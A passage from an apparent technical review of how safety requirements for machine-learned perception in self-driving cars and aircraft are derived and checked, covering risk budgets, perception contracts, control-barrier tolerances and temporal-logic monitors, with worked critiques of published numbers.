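*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) makes the same assumption for an aviation system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a restricted part of an airport. A network looks for the No Entry sign in 12 successive images, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. Pai uses the binomial formula to conclude that the network may miss the sign in at most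 10% of images.

If misses are independent, a miss rate of 10% leads to a failed confirmation in about 5 of 100,000 operations, well below the objective. But a network that detects nine out of ten signs every time and never detects the tenth also misses the sign in 10% of images, and it fails in one operation out of ten, which is 500 times the objective.

Pai concedes that successive images are not independent but keeps the assumption, arguing that the formula is used only to set the requirements and that engineers must later verify the component with real, correlated data. Since the requirements include the original objective of 2 in 10,000, such a test would expose the bad network. But it would do so by checking whole sequences against that objective, so the 10% limit would contribute nothing.

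The limit does not save much testing either. Pai calculates that engineers need at least 26,393 independent samples to be 99.9% sure that the network's error rate is close enough to the measured one. Images from the same approach are not independent, so each sample must come from a separate approach. By this report's own calculation, a direct test of the objective at 99.9% confidence takes about 34,500 approaches without a failure. The direct test is practical in this example because a missed warning counts as a minor failure and the objective is mild, but it is not practical for a car that must not hit people.

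### Keeping a car in its lane

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives safety requirements for the neural network in a car that steers itself along a US highway. It comes from a group at the University of York, where AMLAS also originated. The system has a camera, a network that finds the lane markings, a tracker that estimates the car's distance from the lane centre, and a steering controller. The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lane is 3.7 metres wide, and the speed is 31 metres a second.

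At the top stands the requirement that the car stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ an hour. For the perception system this becomes a limit on the error in the car's lateral position. The error may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ an hour. When the markings disappear, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier detections for at most 0.94 seconds. At the bottom are four requirements on the network:

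- accuracy of at least 0.889;
- recall, the share of real markings that the network finds, above 0.910;
- precision, the share of reported markings that are real, above 0.995;
- a mean squared error below 0.66 metres in the position of correctly detected markings.

Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations to a later paper. The checks below are this report's own reconstruction from the numbers they give.

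The figure of 0.66 metres is plausible, because a centred car has 0.95 metres of lane on each side and an error of that size leaves it 0.29 metres inside the markings. The paper's limit of 0.94 seconds appears later as 94 frames, which implies 100 frames a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres.

For the failure probabilities, Shahbeigi and colleagues cite *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving* (Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues, 2023), which sorts the disengagements that companies testing automated cars in California reported for 2021. A disengagement occurs when the test driver or the system itself ends automated driving. Of 2,629 disengagements, 1,229 were due to perception, and 157 of those were due to lane detection. Multiplying 10⁻⁸ by these shares of the total gives 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ and 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the figures that Shahbeigi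 and colleagues use for perception and for the network.

The budget appears to follow past failures, so the component that failed most often gets the largest allowance. This makes some sense, since the weakest component is probably also the hardest to improve. But the shares come from a mixed fleet of prototypes in 2021, and a disengagement is usually not a near-crash, so they are little help in deciding how much risk lane detection should contribute in this car.

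The accuracy figure starts from the 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that errors persist from frame to frame, and they model this with an error probability that grows by 5% with each frame. They do not print the formula, but the following product over 143 frames gives their result:

p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p < 0.027

An error rate of at most 0.027 means an accuracy of at least 0.973. Each factor in the product should be the probability of an error in one frame, but after 75 frames the factors exceed 1, and the last is about 28. Capping them at 1 raises the permitted error rate to about 0.24, so the mistake happens to make the requirement stricter.

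In the model, a first wrong frame also barely raises the probability that the next is wrong, from 2.7% to 2.8%. But a real network that has mistaken a tar seam for a lane marking will probably do so again a hundredth of a second later. Shahbeigi and colleagues treat errors that are certain to repeat separately. They write that developers must eliminate these errors because probabilities alone cannot deal with them. The budget therefore depends on developers finding all such errors before the car goes on the road.

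The units also don't match. The 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ looks like an hourly rate, since it is a share of one, but in the product it is used as the probability of failure in one run of 143 frames. An hour at 100 frames a second contains about 2,500 such runs. If each could fail with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the hourly failure rate would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 150 times the limit for the entire car.

Shahbeigi and colleagues then lower the accuracy requirement from 0.973 to 0.889, which raises the permitted error rate from 2.7% to 11.1%. They say they balanced the calculated value against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", but they give no calculation for the new one. Their growth formula cannot support it, since the product is about 4 × 10⁷⁸ when p = 0.111. The lower requirement is a judgement, though it may well be safe given the errors the tracker can absorb.

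Recall and precision come from a different model. The network must report markings at least once in any 94 consecutive frames, and from this Shahbeigi and colleagues conclude that it may report none in at most 79.8% of frames. The figure is consistent with multiplying the per-frame probability over 94 frames, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. That calculation assumes independent frames and leaves out even the 5% growth. It also allows a network to report nothing in most frames, provided the gaps fall at random. A stretch of worn paint lasting one second would produce 100 empty frames in a row, which exceeds the limit.

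They use this limit and the 2.7% limit on errors to explore possible mixtures of correct and wrong outputs, and arrive at a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995. One mixture that gives both values has 20.1% correct detections, 0.1% false detections, 2.0% missed markings and 77.8% frames where the network correctly detects nothing. The two limits alone would also permit a recall of 0.88, if all the errors were missed markings. In the mixture above, almost four frames in five show no lane markings, which is unusual for a highway. If every frame shows markings, the 2.7% limit already requires a recall of at least 0.973, so the 0.910 requirement is redundant.

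The limit on position error has the wrong unit, since the mean of squared distances is in square metres. If the limit is read as 0.66 square metres, it allows a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the perception requirement permits. Keeping the typical error below 0.66 metres requires a limit of 0.44 square metres. Even this limit applies to an average over many images, so a network could meet it and still place the markings a metre off for two seconds on one bend.

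### Counting only the errors that can cause a crash

None of these checks would have been possible for SMIRK's 93% accuracy, because it has no derivation. Shahbeigi and colleagues publish a table that links each requirement on the network to the one above it and to the paragraph that justifies the step, so a reader who disagrees with a step can replace it and recalculate. They also tie each set of requirements to a stated part of the operational design domain, so that a number worked out for sunshine is not applied in rain by mistake.

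In ISCaP, the same traceability reduces the work when developers retrain the network, which they may do often. The scenarios, exposure and test sets stay the same. Developers only need to measure the single-frame error rates again and recalculate the bounds above them. They can also use the budget to decide where to focus their work. In the stopped-car case, the easiest improvement is to collect more crowded scenes, which they could not have learned from the average miss rate.

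These error rates differ from standard object detector scores, which count every deviation from the labels. In the stopped-car case, Salay and colleagues count a frame as bad only if the detector misses the vehicle directly ahead. Missing a cyclist on the far pavement or a parked van two lanes away does not affect this error rate, though either could count in another pattern. (The definition printed in the paper has the sign reversed and counts the harmless frames, but the calculations use the correct version.) Of two detectors with the same average score, the one whose mistakes are harmless can therefore have the lower error rate.

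Such a measure remains useful even without the independence assumption. Engineers can apply the same definition of a harmful miss to recorded approaches of 55 frames and count how often misses come in long runs and on which vehicles. A few thousand approaches would show whether misses cluster, and so whether the binomial formula is roughly correct, though they would be too few to establish a rate of one in 80 million.

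## Calculating how much perception error a controller can tolerate

An error rate treats each output as right or wrong, but many perception networks estimate a quantity, such as the car's distance from the middle of the lane, and these estimates are always slightly off. Engineers can take the controller and the car's motion as given and calculate how large the error can become before the car leaves its safe states.

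### Keeping a car inside a band

Let x be the car's offset from the lane centre in metres, and let the network report x + e, where e is the perception error. The controller moves the car back towards the centre at a speed proportional to the reported offset. Wind and the slope of the road push it sideways at a speed w, which never exceeds W in either direction. The offset then changes at the rate

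x′ = −k(x + e) + w

where k, the gain, sets how strongly the controller responds. The car must stay in the band |x| ≤ r.

The car can leave the band only across an edge, so it is enough to show that it never moves outwards when it is at one. At x = r, the worst combination is an outward push of W and an error of −ε, which makes the car appear closer to the centre than it is. The car does not move outwards if −k(r − ε) + W ≤ 0, which gives

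ε ≤ r − W/k

The other edge gives the same limit. When this limit holds, the band is a *control-invariant set*, a set of states that the controller never lets the system leave. The car in the York highway case had 0.95 metres of lane on each side, so r = 0.9 metres is a reasonable choice. With W = 0.2 metres a second and k = 0.5 per second, the allowance for wind takes up 0.4 of those 0.9 metres, so the network may be wrong by up to 0.5 metres.

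A higher gain reduces the effect of the wind, but it helps only if the controller reacts promptly. The next table gives the tolerable error for a car that starts in the centre, first with no delay and then with commands based on an image half a second old.

| Gain k (per second) | No delay | Half-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| 1 | 0.70 m | 0.63 m |
| 2 | 0.80 m | 0.21 m |
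| 4 | 0.85 m | none |

Without delay, the tolerance approaches but never reaches 0.9 metres, because an error that large makes a car at the edge appear to be in the centre, so the controller does not correct it. With the delay, a strong controller keeps steering after the car has come back, so the car swings past the centre. Errors that change sign in step with the swings make them larger, and the last column accounts for this. At k = 4, the swings grow even with perfect perception. A network can therefore be accurate enough for one controller but not for another.

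The limit of 0.5 metres applies at the edge of the band. Closer to the centre, the car has room to recover from a larger error. Suppose the car receives a new estimate every 0.1 seconds and holds its steering command in between. At an offset of 0.8 metres, a single estimate can then be wrong by up to 2.4 metres without taking the car out of the band. At the centre, the formula gives a limit of 17.6 metres, but the car would reach its steering limit at a much smaller error. A requirement of 0.5 metres everywhere is sufficient but much stricter than needed to meet the safety goal.

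### Controllers designed for an uncertain estimate

Someone still has to show that the network's error stays within the limit. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) derive a bound from the training data. They consider systems with known linear dynamics and treat the camera and the network together as one noisy sensor. They know the network's error at each training state and assume that, within some radius of that state, the error grows by at most S per unit of distance. For example, if the error at a training state is 0.1 metres and S is 0.5, the error is at most 0.5 metres anywhere within 0.8 metres of that state.

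To estimate S, they sample more images around each training state, take the steepest observed growth, and add a margin for the gaps between samples. The number of images needed rises quickly with the number of quantities in the state. With gaps of a tenth of the radius, one quantity requires about 10 images per training state, and four require about 10,000.

This bound holds only near the training data. The controller must therefore keep the system close to states visited in training, which it can do only while the errors are small. Dean and colleagues avoid a circular argument by limiting how errors build on each other. A small departure from the training states may cause some extra error, but that error must then cause a smaller departure. Their analysis concentrates on the case where the state alone determines the image. Fog needs separate treatment because it changes the image without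 moving the car.

A controller can also allow for the error when it chooses each command. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, start from an ordinary control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly in the safe states, such as the distance to the edge of the band. If a(x) is the rate at which h changes without any command and b(x)·u is the effect of a command u, the controller may use only commands that satisfy

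a(x) + b(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all.

The controller has only an estimate x̂, which differs from the true state by at most ε. The measurement-robust condition is

a(x̂) + b(x̂)·u − ε(L_a + L_α + L_b‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

The constants L_a, L_α and L_b are upper bounds on how much a, α(h) and b can change per unit change in state. The subtracted term accounts for the worst true state consistent with the estimate. It grows with the size of the command because a strong command can do more harm if the estimate is wrong. In a simple case, the car may approach an edge 0.5 metres away at up to 0.5 metres a second. A possible error of 0.2 metres in the distance estimate lowers that limit to 0.3 metres a second.

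Dean and colleagues then turn the condition round to find the largest error for which a safe command still exists. A sufficient limit in state x is

ε(x) < max{ ‖b(x)‖ / (2L_b), (a(x) + α(h(x))) / (2(L_a + L_α)) }

The limit is high where commands strongly affect h or where the system would stay safe for the moment without any command, and low elsewhere.

Dean and colleagues use this limit to derive a requirement on the training data. In their error model, n training images within a radius γ of a state leave an error of at most Lγ + σ/√n, where L reflects how quickly the true answer varies and σ reflects the noise in the labels. To keep this error below ε(x), engineers need more than σ²/(ε(x) − Lγ)² images within that radius. If the margin ε(x) − Lγ is half as large in one region as in another, that region needs four times as many images. Few derivations lead from a safety condition to a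 number of training images, but this one relies on an error model that Dean and colleagues describe as simplified. They point out that machine learning research usually studies average error, whereas a safety guarantee needs a bound on the error at every point.

One test of the method used a simulated Segway, which must keep its tilt within limits. A model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the Segway's position and tilt from a virtual camera. With an ordinary barrier function, the Segway left the safe set, although the estimation error in that run never exceeded 0.183. With the robust version, set for errors up to 0.2, it stayed within it. The largest error in that run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound, so the guarantee did not strictly apply. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) uses this kind of robust barrier function in a larger estimation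 and control pipeline.

### Mapping the tolerance across the lane

Engineers who already have a controller can calculate how much perception error it can tolerate in each region of its state space. Hsieh and colleagues do this for a simulated electric car that follows a lane at 2.8 metres a second, using the LaneNet network to find the lane markings. They divide the car's possible offsets and headings into a grid of 40, 80 or 160 cells. In each cell, they use a linear regression on sample images to estimate the network's typical output for each true position, including any systematic bias. An optimisation program then searches for the output closest to this typical value that would make the car's next state break the invariant. The distance between the two is the tolerable error for that cell.

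The resulting map from true states to permitted outputs is safe by construction, and the program checker CBMC confirmed this on the C code of the controller and the vehicle model. Hsieh and colleagues then measured how often LaneNet's actual outputs fell inside the permitted sets. On the finest grid, more than 90% of the outputs did so in several cells.

Some of the worst scores were in the middle of the lane, where the car is safest, because the invariant required the tracking error, a combined measure of offset and heading, never to increase. For a perfectly centred car, almost any perception error breaks that rule. Hsieh and colleagues replaced it with the weaker rule that the tracking error stay below 1.27, and the poor scores in the middle disappeared. Poor scores remained in two corners of the map, where the car is unsafe. Staying in the lane requires only the weaker rule, so the strict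 tolerance in the middle came from the invariant chosen for the proof.

A second case, a robot that drives between rows of corn using a different network and controller, showed almost the same pattern under the stricter rule.

### Perception contracts

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues developed this approach further in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023). Their contracts take the form of decision trees, according to Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. A *perception contract* M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted perception outputs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, state two conditions that it must meet:

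- Conformance: in every state and environment considered, the actual perception output lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the closed loop meets the safety requirement if perception returns values from M(x), whichever values those are.

For the car in the band, "within 0.5 metres of the true offset" is a correct contract, and whether it conforms depends on the network. A network could easily satisfy a contract of 5 metres, but that contract would not keep the car in its lane. If a contract is correct and conforms, and the states considered include every state the system can reach, the real system meets the safety requirement.

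Hsieh and colleagues' method takes the size of the permitted sets from the controller, which ensures correctness, and then measures conformance. Li and colleagues work in the opposite order. They run the perception system on simulated images, fit the centre of M(x) by regression, and make its radius large enough to contain a chosen share of the outputs. They then check whether a contract this loose still keeps the system safe. In heavy fog or strong glare it may not, so their algorithm, DaRePC (data and requirement guided refinement of perception contracts), also searches for the environments in which it does:

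1. Start with all initial positions and environments of interest, and learn a contract from samples.
2. Calculate every state the system could reach if perception returned any value the contract permits.
3. If all these states meet the requirement, accept the contract.
4. If at some moment none of them does, report these initial positions and environments as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, split the initial positions into smaller groups, remove environments in which the estimates are far from the truth, learn a new contract and return to step 2.

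The environments shrink towards a nominal one, such as clear air and normal light, in which at least one run is known to succeed. Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm ends with either a correct contract or a real counterexample. The proof assumes full conformance. It also assumes that the contracts converge to the network's actual behaviour as the environments shrink, and that the system always meets or misses the requirement by at least some fixed positive margin.

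### Landing an aircraft and flying through gates

Li and colleagues applied DaRePC to two simulated flight systems. One uses a camera to land an aircraft, starting 2.3 kilometres out and 120 metres up. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of progressively smaller boxes as it descends. In the other system, a drone flies through a sequence of gates and estimates its position from images with a particle filter, which makes many guesses and keeps those that fit the camera's view.

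| | Landing | Drone gates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the state | 6 | 12 |
| Environment varied | Ambient light, sun angle | Fog, ambient light |
| Conformance required | 90% | 70% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance on the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during test flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Failed flights in accepted environments | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
| Failed flights in removed environments | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

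The last two rows suggest that the algorithm removed environments that really were dangerous. It also found a combination of ambient light and sun angle that a tester might have missed. When ambient light was close to normal and the sun was at an angle of 0.25 to 0.4 radians to the runway, glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. At the same sun angle but with much weaker ambient light, landings were reliable because the sun made up for the missing light. A rule such as "land only in normal light" would have allowed the dangerous case and excluded a safe one.

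These landings started from a region 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high. When Li and colleagues enlarged it to 30 by 10 by 40 metres, DaRePC returned a counterexample. All 30 test flights from the positions and environments the tool reported broke the requirement.

The proof of safety requires every output to lie within the contract, but 410 of the 30,000 estimates from the 30 successful landings fell outside it, or about 14 per landing. One flight also left the set of states the algorithm had calculated as reachable, although it still landed within the requirement. The test flights are therefore evidence of safety separate from the proof, and thirty landings without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

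### Using a contract while the system runs

A contract gives the permitted outputs for a known true state, so engineers can use it in a simulator or on labelled data. On the road, the car has only the estimate and must infer which true states could have produced it. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) train a small network to do this. Their *inverse perception contract* takes an estimate and returns a region that contains the true value with high probability.

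They tested it on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad and switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres square and 5 centimetres high. If the region was too large to fit the box, the quadcopter flew to a new position and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 attempts with this check, and once in 10 when it accepted its first estimate.

The inverse contract was reliable only under the conditions in which Sun and colleagues had collected its training data. The main source of error was the delay between the camera image and the quadcopter's own position measurement. At the camera buffer setting used for training, the region did not contain the true position in 0.19% of measurements. Larger buffers increased the delay, and at the largest setting the rate rose to 11.05% with the same camera and landing pad.

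In their September 2026 paper, Miao and colleagues use the same idea to correct perception in a simulated car with adaptive cruise control. The car has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. For each estimate, a learned model returns a set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts as if the car were in the riskiest one. If the gap estimated from the camera is 20 metres but the true gap could be as small as 14, the car brakes as if it were 14.

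Miao and colleagues combined three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the actual networks, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog and rain, but in none of the other nine. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe. In those 33, the car took on average 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception, so the correction did not work simply by making the car drive very slowly.

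They attribute the 12 remaining failures to sets that did not contain the true state. On test data, the sets contained it 91.2% of the time. The choice of controller seems to matter too. Nine of the failures occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third, although all three faced the same roads and weather. Differences in the route each car took could explain part of this, but the pattern also fits the calculation for the car in the band, where the tolerable error depends on the gain and the delay.

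The theorem behind the correction assumes that a command safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. This is plausible for the gap ahead, since braking hard enough for a 14-metre gap is also hard enough for a 20-metre one. It is doubtful for lane position, because a car near the left edge must steer right, and the same command could push a car near the right edge out of its lane. If the camera image fits both positions, choosing the riskier one does not guarantee safety.

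### What conformance on samples can prove

The main objection to all these methods is that no finite error bound holds for every image a camera might produce. Mud on the lens or an unfamiliar road surface can make an estimate wrong by any amount, and engineers can check whether errors stay within the bound only on the images they have sampled. Hsieh and colleagues accept this and warn against reading their scores as the probability that the car is safe, because they sampled states and environments evenly, while some occur more often than others in real driving. Li and colleagues list changes in the data after deployment as a limitation of their guarantees.

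Even when measured on the right data, a conformance figure such as a miss rate does not show whether errors occur in consecutive images. Suppose the car is at the edge of the band, 0.9 metres from the lane centre, and the estimate is wrong by 2 metres in the direction that steers the car further out. If the error lasts for one image, the car drifts out by about 7 centimetres and the next estimate brings it back. If it lasts for two seconds, the car ends up 1.85 metres from the centre, with half its width in the next lane.

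More samples would provide only limited assurance. About 7 million independent samples without a failure would show, with 99.9% confidence, that at most one estimate in a million falls outside the contract. Since a landing uses 1,000 estimates, the contract could still fail in about one landing in 1,000.

Supporters of contracts can reply that the perception system had no usable specification before. A tester given only "Estimate the aircraft's position accurately" would not know what to measure. A contract sets a permitted error for each position, derived from the controller and the safety requirement. A failed test also shows where the network fails. For the landing system, this was in low sun in normal light, which engineers could exclude from the operational design domain or address with more training images. None of the requirements copied into SMIRK could have done this, because none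 depended on what the car would do with a wrong estimate.

This is a good reason to use contracts to set requirements and find weak conditions. However, a sampled contract still does not prove safety, and the published conformance figures are far from the failure rates that a risk budget requires.

Contracts of this kind also suit some perception tasks better than others. They can limit the error in an estimated lane or runway position because that error is a distance. But if a detector misses a pedestrian completely, it reports no position, so no limit in metres can cover the mistake. Misses need a requirement on the sequence of outputs instead.

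## Requirements over sequences of frames

In the stopped-car case, one missed frame was harmless, but 14 could lead to a crash. A property of a single frame cannot distinguish these cases, so engineers need requirements on sequences of frames.

Errors other than misses also build up over time. Before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, different sensors had detected her, but the perception system did not settle on one class for her, so the car could not predict her path. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) use this case to argue that frame-by-frame scores are inadequate for a perception system inside a car.

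SMIRK's limit on misses in five-image sequences is a requirement over time, but its English wording does not specify whether the sequences overlap or what happens if the pedestrian walks out of the picture after the third image. Engineers have to settle such questions to write the rule in a formal logic.

### Temporal logic

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with extra operators for time. Its formulas are true or false of a *trace*, which here is a list of frames, each with the objects that the detector reported in it. The basic operators are:

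- ○φ ("next"): φ is true in the next frame;
- □φ ("always"): φ is true in this frame and every later one;
- ◇φ ("eventually"): φ is true in this frame or some later one;
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ becomes true at some point, and φ is true in every frame before that.

For example, □(brake → ◇stopped) means that whenever the car brakes, it sooner or later comes to a stop.

These operators work well for a fixed set of signals, such as speed and brake pressure. But the number of pedestrians changes from frame to frame, and a rule about one of them must refer to the same person in several frames. *Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic* (Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues, 2018) introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) for this purpose. In TQTL, ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("for at least one") range over the objects in a frame. A *freeze* operator stores the current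 frame's number so a later part of the formula can count from it.

TQTL also gives each formula a *quality value*, a number that is positive if the trace satisfies the formula. For example, if quality is confidence minus the required minimum, a detection with confidence 0.57 has quality −0.03 when 0.6 is required. Engineers can therefore see whether a detector failed and how badly.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues' Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) adds spatial operators. It treats each bounding box as a set of points, so a formula can require that two boxes overlap, or that their intersection cover a tenth of a box's area. One example rule requires every detected car's box to overlap with itself over at least three frames. The rule is violated if the camera captures frames too slowly or the box jumps.

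### Eight frames by hand

Take the requirement that a pedestrian whom the detector reports within 30 metres must stay reported for the next five frames, unless they leave the view. In a notation close to STPL it reads:

□ ∀p@x. ( C(p) = pedestrian ∧ d(p) ≤ 30 → □( 1 ≤ F − x ≤ 5 → seen(p) ∨ left(p) ) )

The first part picks out every frame and every object p in it, and stores the frame's number as x. If the class C(p) is "pedestrian" and the distance d(p) is at most 30 metres, the second part requires that in each of the next five frames, either the detector reports p, which makes seen(p) true, or p has left the view. F is the number of the frame being checked. The car receives no signal when a person leaves the view, so left(p) is instead true if the last box reported for p touched the edge of the image.

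In the invented trace below, a car drives at 10 metres a second and takes ten images a second. A dash means the detector did not report the person.

| Frame | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 (true distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 m | 12 m | – (15 m) |
| 1 | 31 m | 11 m | – (14 m) |
| 2 | 30 m | 10 m, at image edge | – (13 m) |
| 3 | 29 m | – | – (12 m) |
| 4 | – | – | – (11 m) |
| 5 | 27 m | – | – (10 m) |
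| 6 | 26 m | – | – (9 m) |
| 7 | 25 m | – | – (8 m) |

Person 2 is within 30 metres from the start and disappears after frame 2. The last box touched the edge, so left(p) is true from frame 3 on and the rule holds.

Person 1 is too far away in frames 0 and 1 for the rule to apply. In frame 2 the distance is exactly 30 metres, so the rule covers frames 3 to 7. It fails in frame 4, because the detector reports nothing and the box in frame 3 was in the middle of the image. One failure makes the whole formula false. (For frames 3 to 7, the five-frame window runs past the end of the trace, and □ covers only the frames that exist.)

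That single miss was harmless. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing a rule that is too strict, for instance by requiring success in four frames out of five. Person 1 appears in four of the five frames after frame 2, and no other five-frame window has more than one miss, so the trace passes the relaxed rule.

Person 3 stands in the car's path, but the detector never reports them. The formula applies to every *reported* object p, so it doesn't cover this person. By frame 7 the car is 8 metres away, and it needs about 10 metres to stop with the friction and 0.3-second delay assumed at the outset. The trace therefore satisfies the formula even though it ends in a collision.

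### Objects that the detector never reports

A rule that only compares a detector's outputs with one another cannot catch this kind of failure. Hekmatnejad and colleagues state that their example formulas assume the detector always detects objects.

One partial remedy is to use ground truth. STPL also accepts traces that contain it next to the detector's output, and a rule can then limit how far and how often the two differ. This requires labels, so it works in a laboratory but not on the road. Engineers could also compare sensors. Hekmatnejad and colleagues mention checking that every three-dimensional box contains at least one laser point. The reverse check, that every cluster of laser points on the road lies in some box, would reveal person 3 if the laser scanner picked them up.

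A rule that refers to earlier frames can catch late detections. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks such rules while the perception system runs. One rule requires any object detected with confidence above 0.8, away from the image margins, to have been detected in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. If the detector first reported person 3 in frame 8, in the middle of the image, the tool would raise an alarm. An alarm doesn't always mean a mistake, because the tool would also raise one for a child who steps out from behind a van and is detected at the first opportunity.

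Rules that don't need ground truth are still useful because recorded video is plentiful and labels are expensive. Mallick (2023) used TQTL and PerceMon to monitor a pedestrian detector on poorly lit videos, to show without annotation that its quality suffers in low light. The method can show that a detector flickers more at night than by day, but it cannot count the people the detector misses in every frame.

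### Checking the rules on real video

Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied their rules to six successive images from KITTI, the dataset also used in the stopped-car case. One rule requires an object to keep the class it is first given. The detector, SqueezeDet, violated this rule by labelling object 2 a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the third.

Another rule requires each new object to be present in the next two frames. It also failed, but the published data show that a violation can point to the wrong object. In the first frame, object 4 is a pedestrian on the right of the image. In the second frame, a pedestrian's box numbered 3 appears 16 pixels further right, and it is almost certainly the same person. The box numbered 3 in the first frame has disappeared. It lay entirely inside the cyclist's box, so it may have been a second detection of the cyclist. Object 4 therefore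 violates the rule, although the detector still detected that person, and object 3 satisfies it. Persistence rules written this way test the numbering as well as the detector. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assigned these numbers by hand and note that some objects are not tracked correctly.

They also describe how to do without the numbers by looking for a later box of the same class that overlaps the earlier one. This makes the formulas longer and requires more computation. Checking an arbitrary STPL formula can take impractically long, but they identify a restricted set of formulas for which the time grows only polynomially. Their tool works on recorded data, and it found inconsistent labels in the KITTI ground truth.

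PerceMon is fast enough for use in a car. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that in a simulator, with one detector and one tracker, it took about 7 microseconds per frame for two objects and about half a millisecond for ten. They don't report how often the detector broke the rules.

Errors in the formulas are easy to overlook. PerceMon's second example is meant to require that each object's box overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%. As printed, the formula requires only that the previous frame contain some object q such that, *if* q is the same object, the boxes overlap. Any other object in the previous frame satisfies this, so the rule almost never fails in a scene with several objects. Requiring that q be the same object *and* that the boxes overlap would fix it.

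A correct formula can still contain the wrong numbers. Arizona State University's *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, a patent on TQTL, includes a rule that an object classified as a cyclist must keep that class for five frames with a confidence above 0.6. A relaxed version also accepts a pedestrian whose box centre is within 40 pixels of the cyclist's, and with this change the recorded data satisfy the rule. Whether the change is safe depends on the planner. If the planner treats a cyclist moving at 5 metres per second as a pedestrian walking at 1.5, its predicted position will be 3.5 metres off after one second.

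Neither the five frames nor the 40 pixels follows from anything the car does. The project summary *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* asks how many frames a misclassification may last. Engineers can write the answer in temporal logic, but they have to calculate it from the rest of the system.

### Calculating the permitted sequences for TaxiNet

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) carries out such a calculation for an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

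They model the controller and the aircraft's motion as a *labelled transition system*, a set of states connected by arrows, each labelled with an event such as an estimate, a command or a change of position. The simplest version has three positions (left, centre, right) and three headings (left, straight, right), so the network has nine possible outputs. For each output, the controller tells the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft then moves to a new position and heading, or enters an error state if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

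With perfect perception the model never reaches an error. Păsăreanu and colleagues then let the network output anything at all and calculate the *weakest assumption*. This is the condition on the network that is both necessary and sufficient for safety: the system is safe with a given network if and only if the network meets it. A stronger condition would reject some networks that are safe. The calculation has five steps:

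1. Combine the controller, the motion and the safety requirement in one transition system with an error state.
2. Mark as errors all states from which the aircraft can reach an error before the network's next output, since no output can then prevent it.
3. Follow every sequence of outputs and collect all the states in which the aircraft could be. If one of them is an error, forbid the sequence.
4. Permit all sequences that cannot occur in this system, since they do no harm.
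5. Remove the error state. The remaining transition system describes exactly the permitted sequences.

With three positions, the model of the controller and the aircraft has 99 states, and the assumption has 7. With 101 positions, the model has 92,709 states, the assumption has 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds on a laptop.

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate the assumption in two forms. One refers only to the network's outputs, so a monitor can check it during taxiing. The other also refers to the aircraft's true state, and from it they extract requirements on single images. The requirements for the left half of the taxiway mirror those for the right half, which are listed below.

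| True position and heading | Permitted outputs |
|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Any |
| Centre, heading right | Any that do not make the controller turn right |
| Right, straight | Any that do not make the controller turn right |
| Right, heading right | Only those that make the controller turn left |

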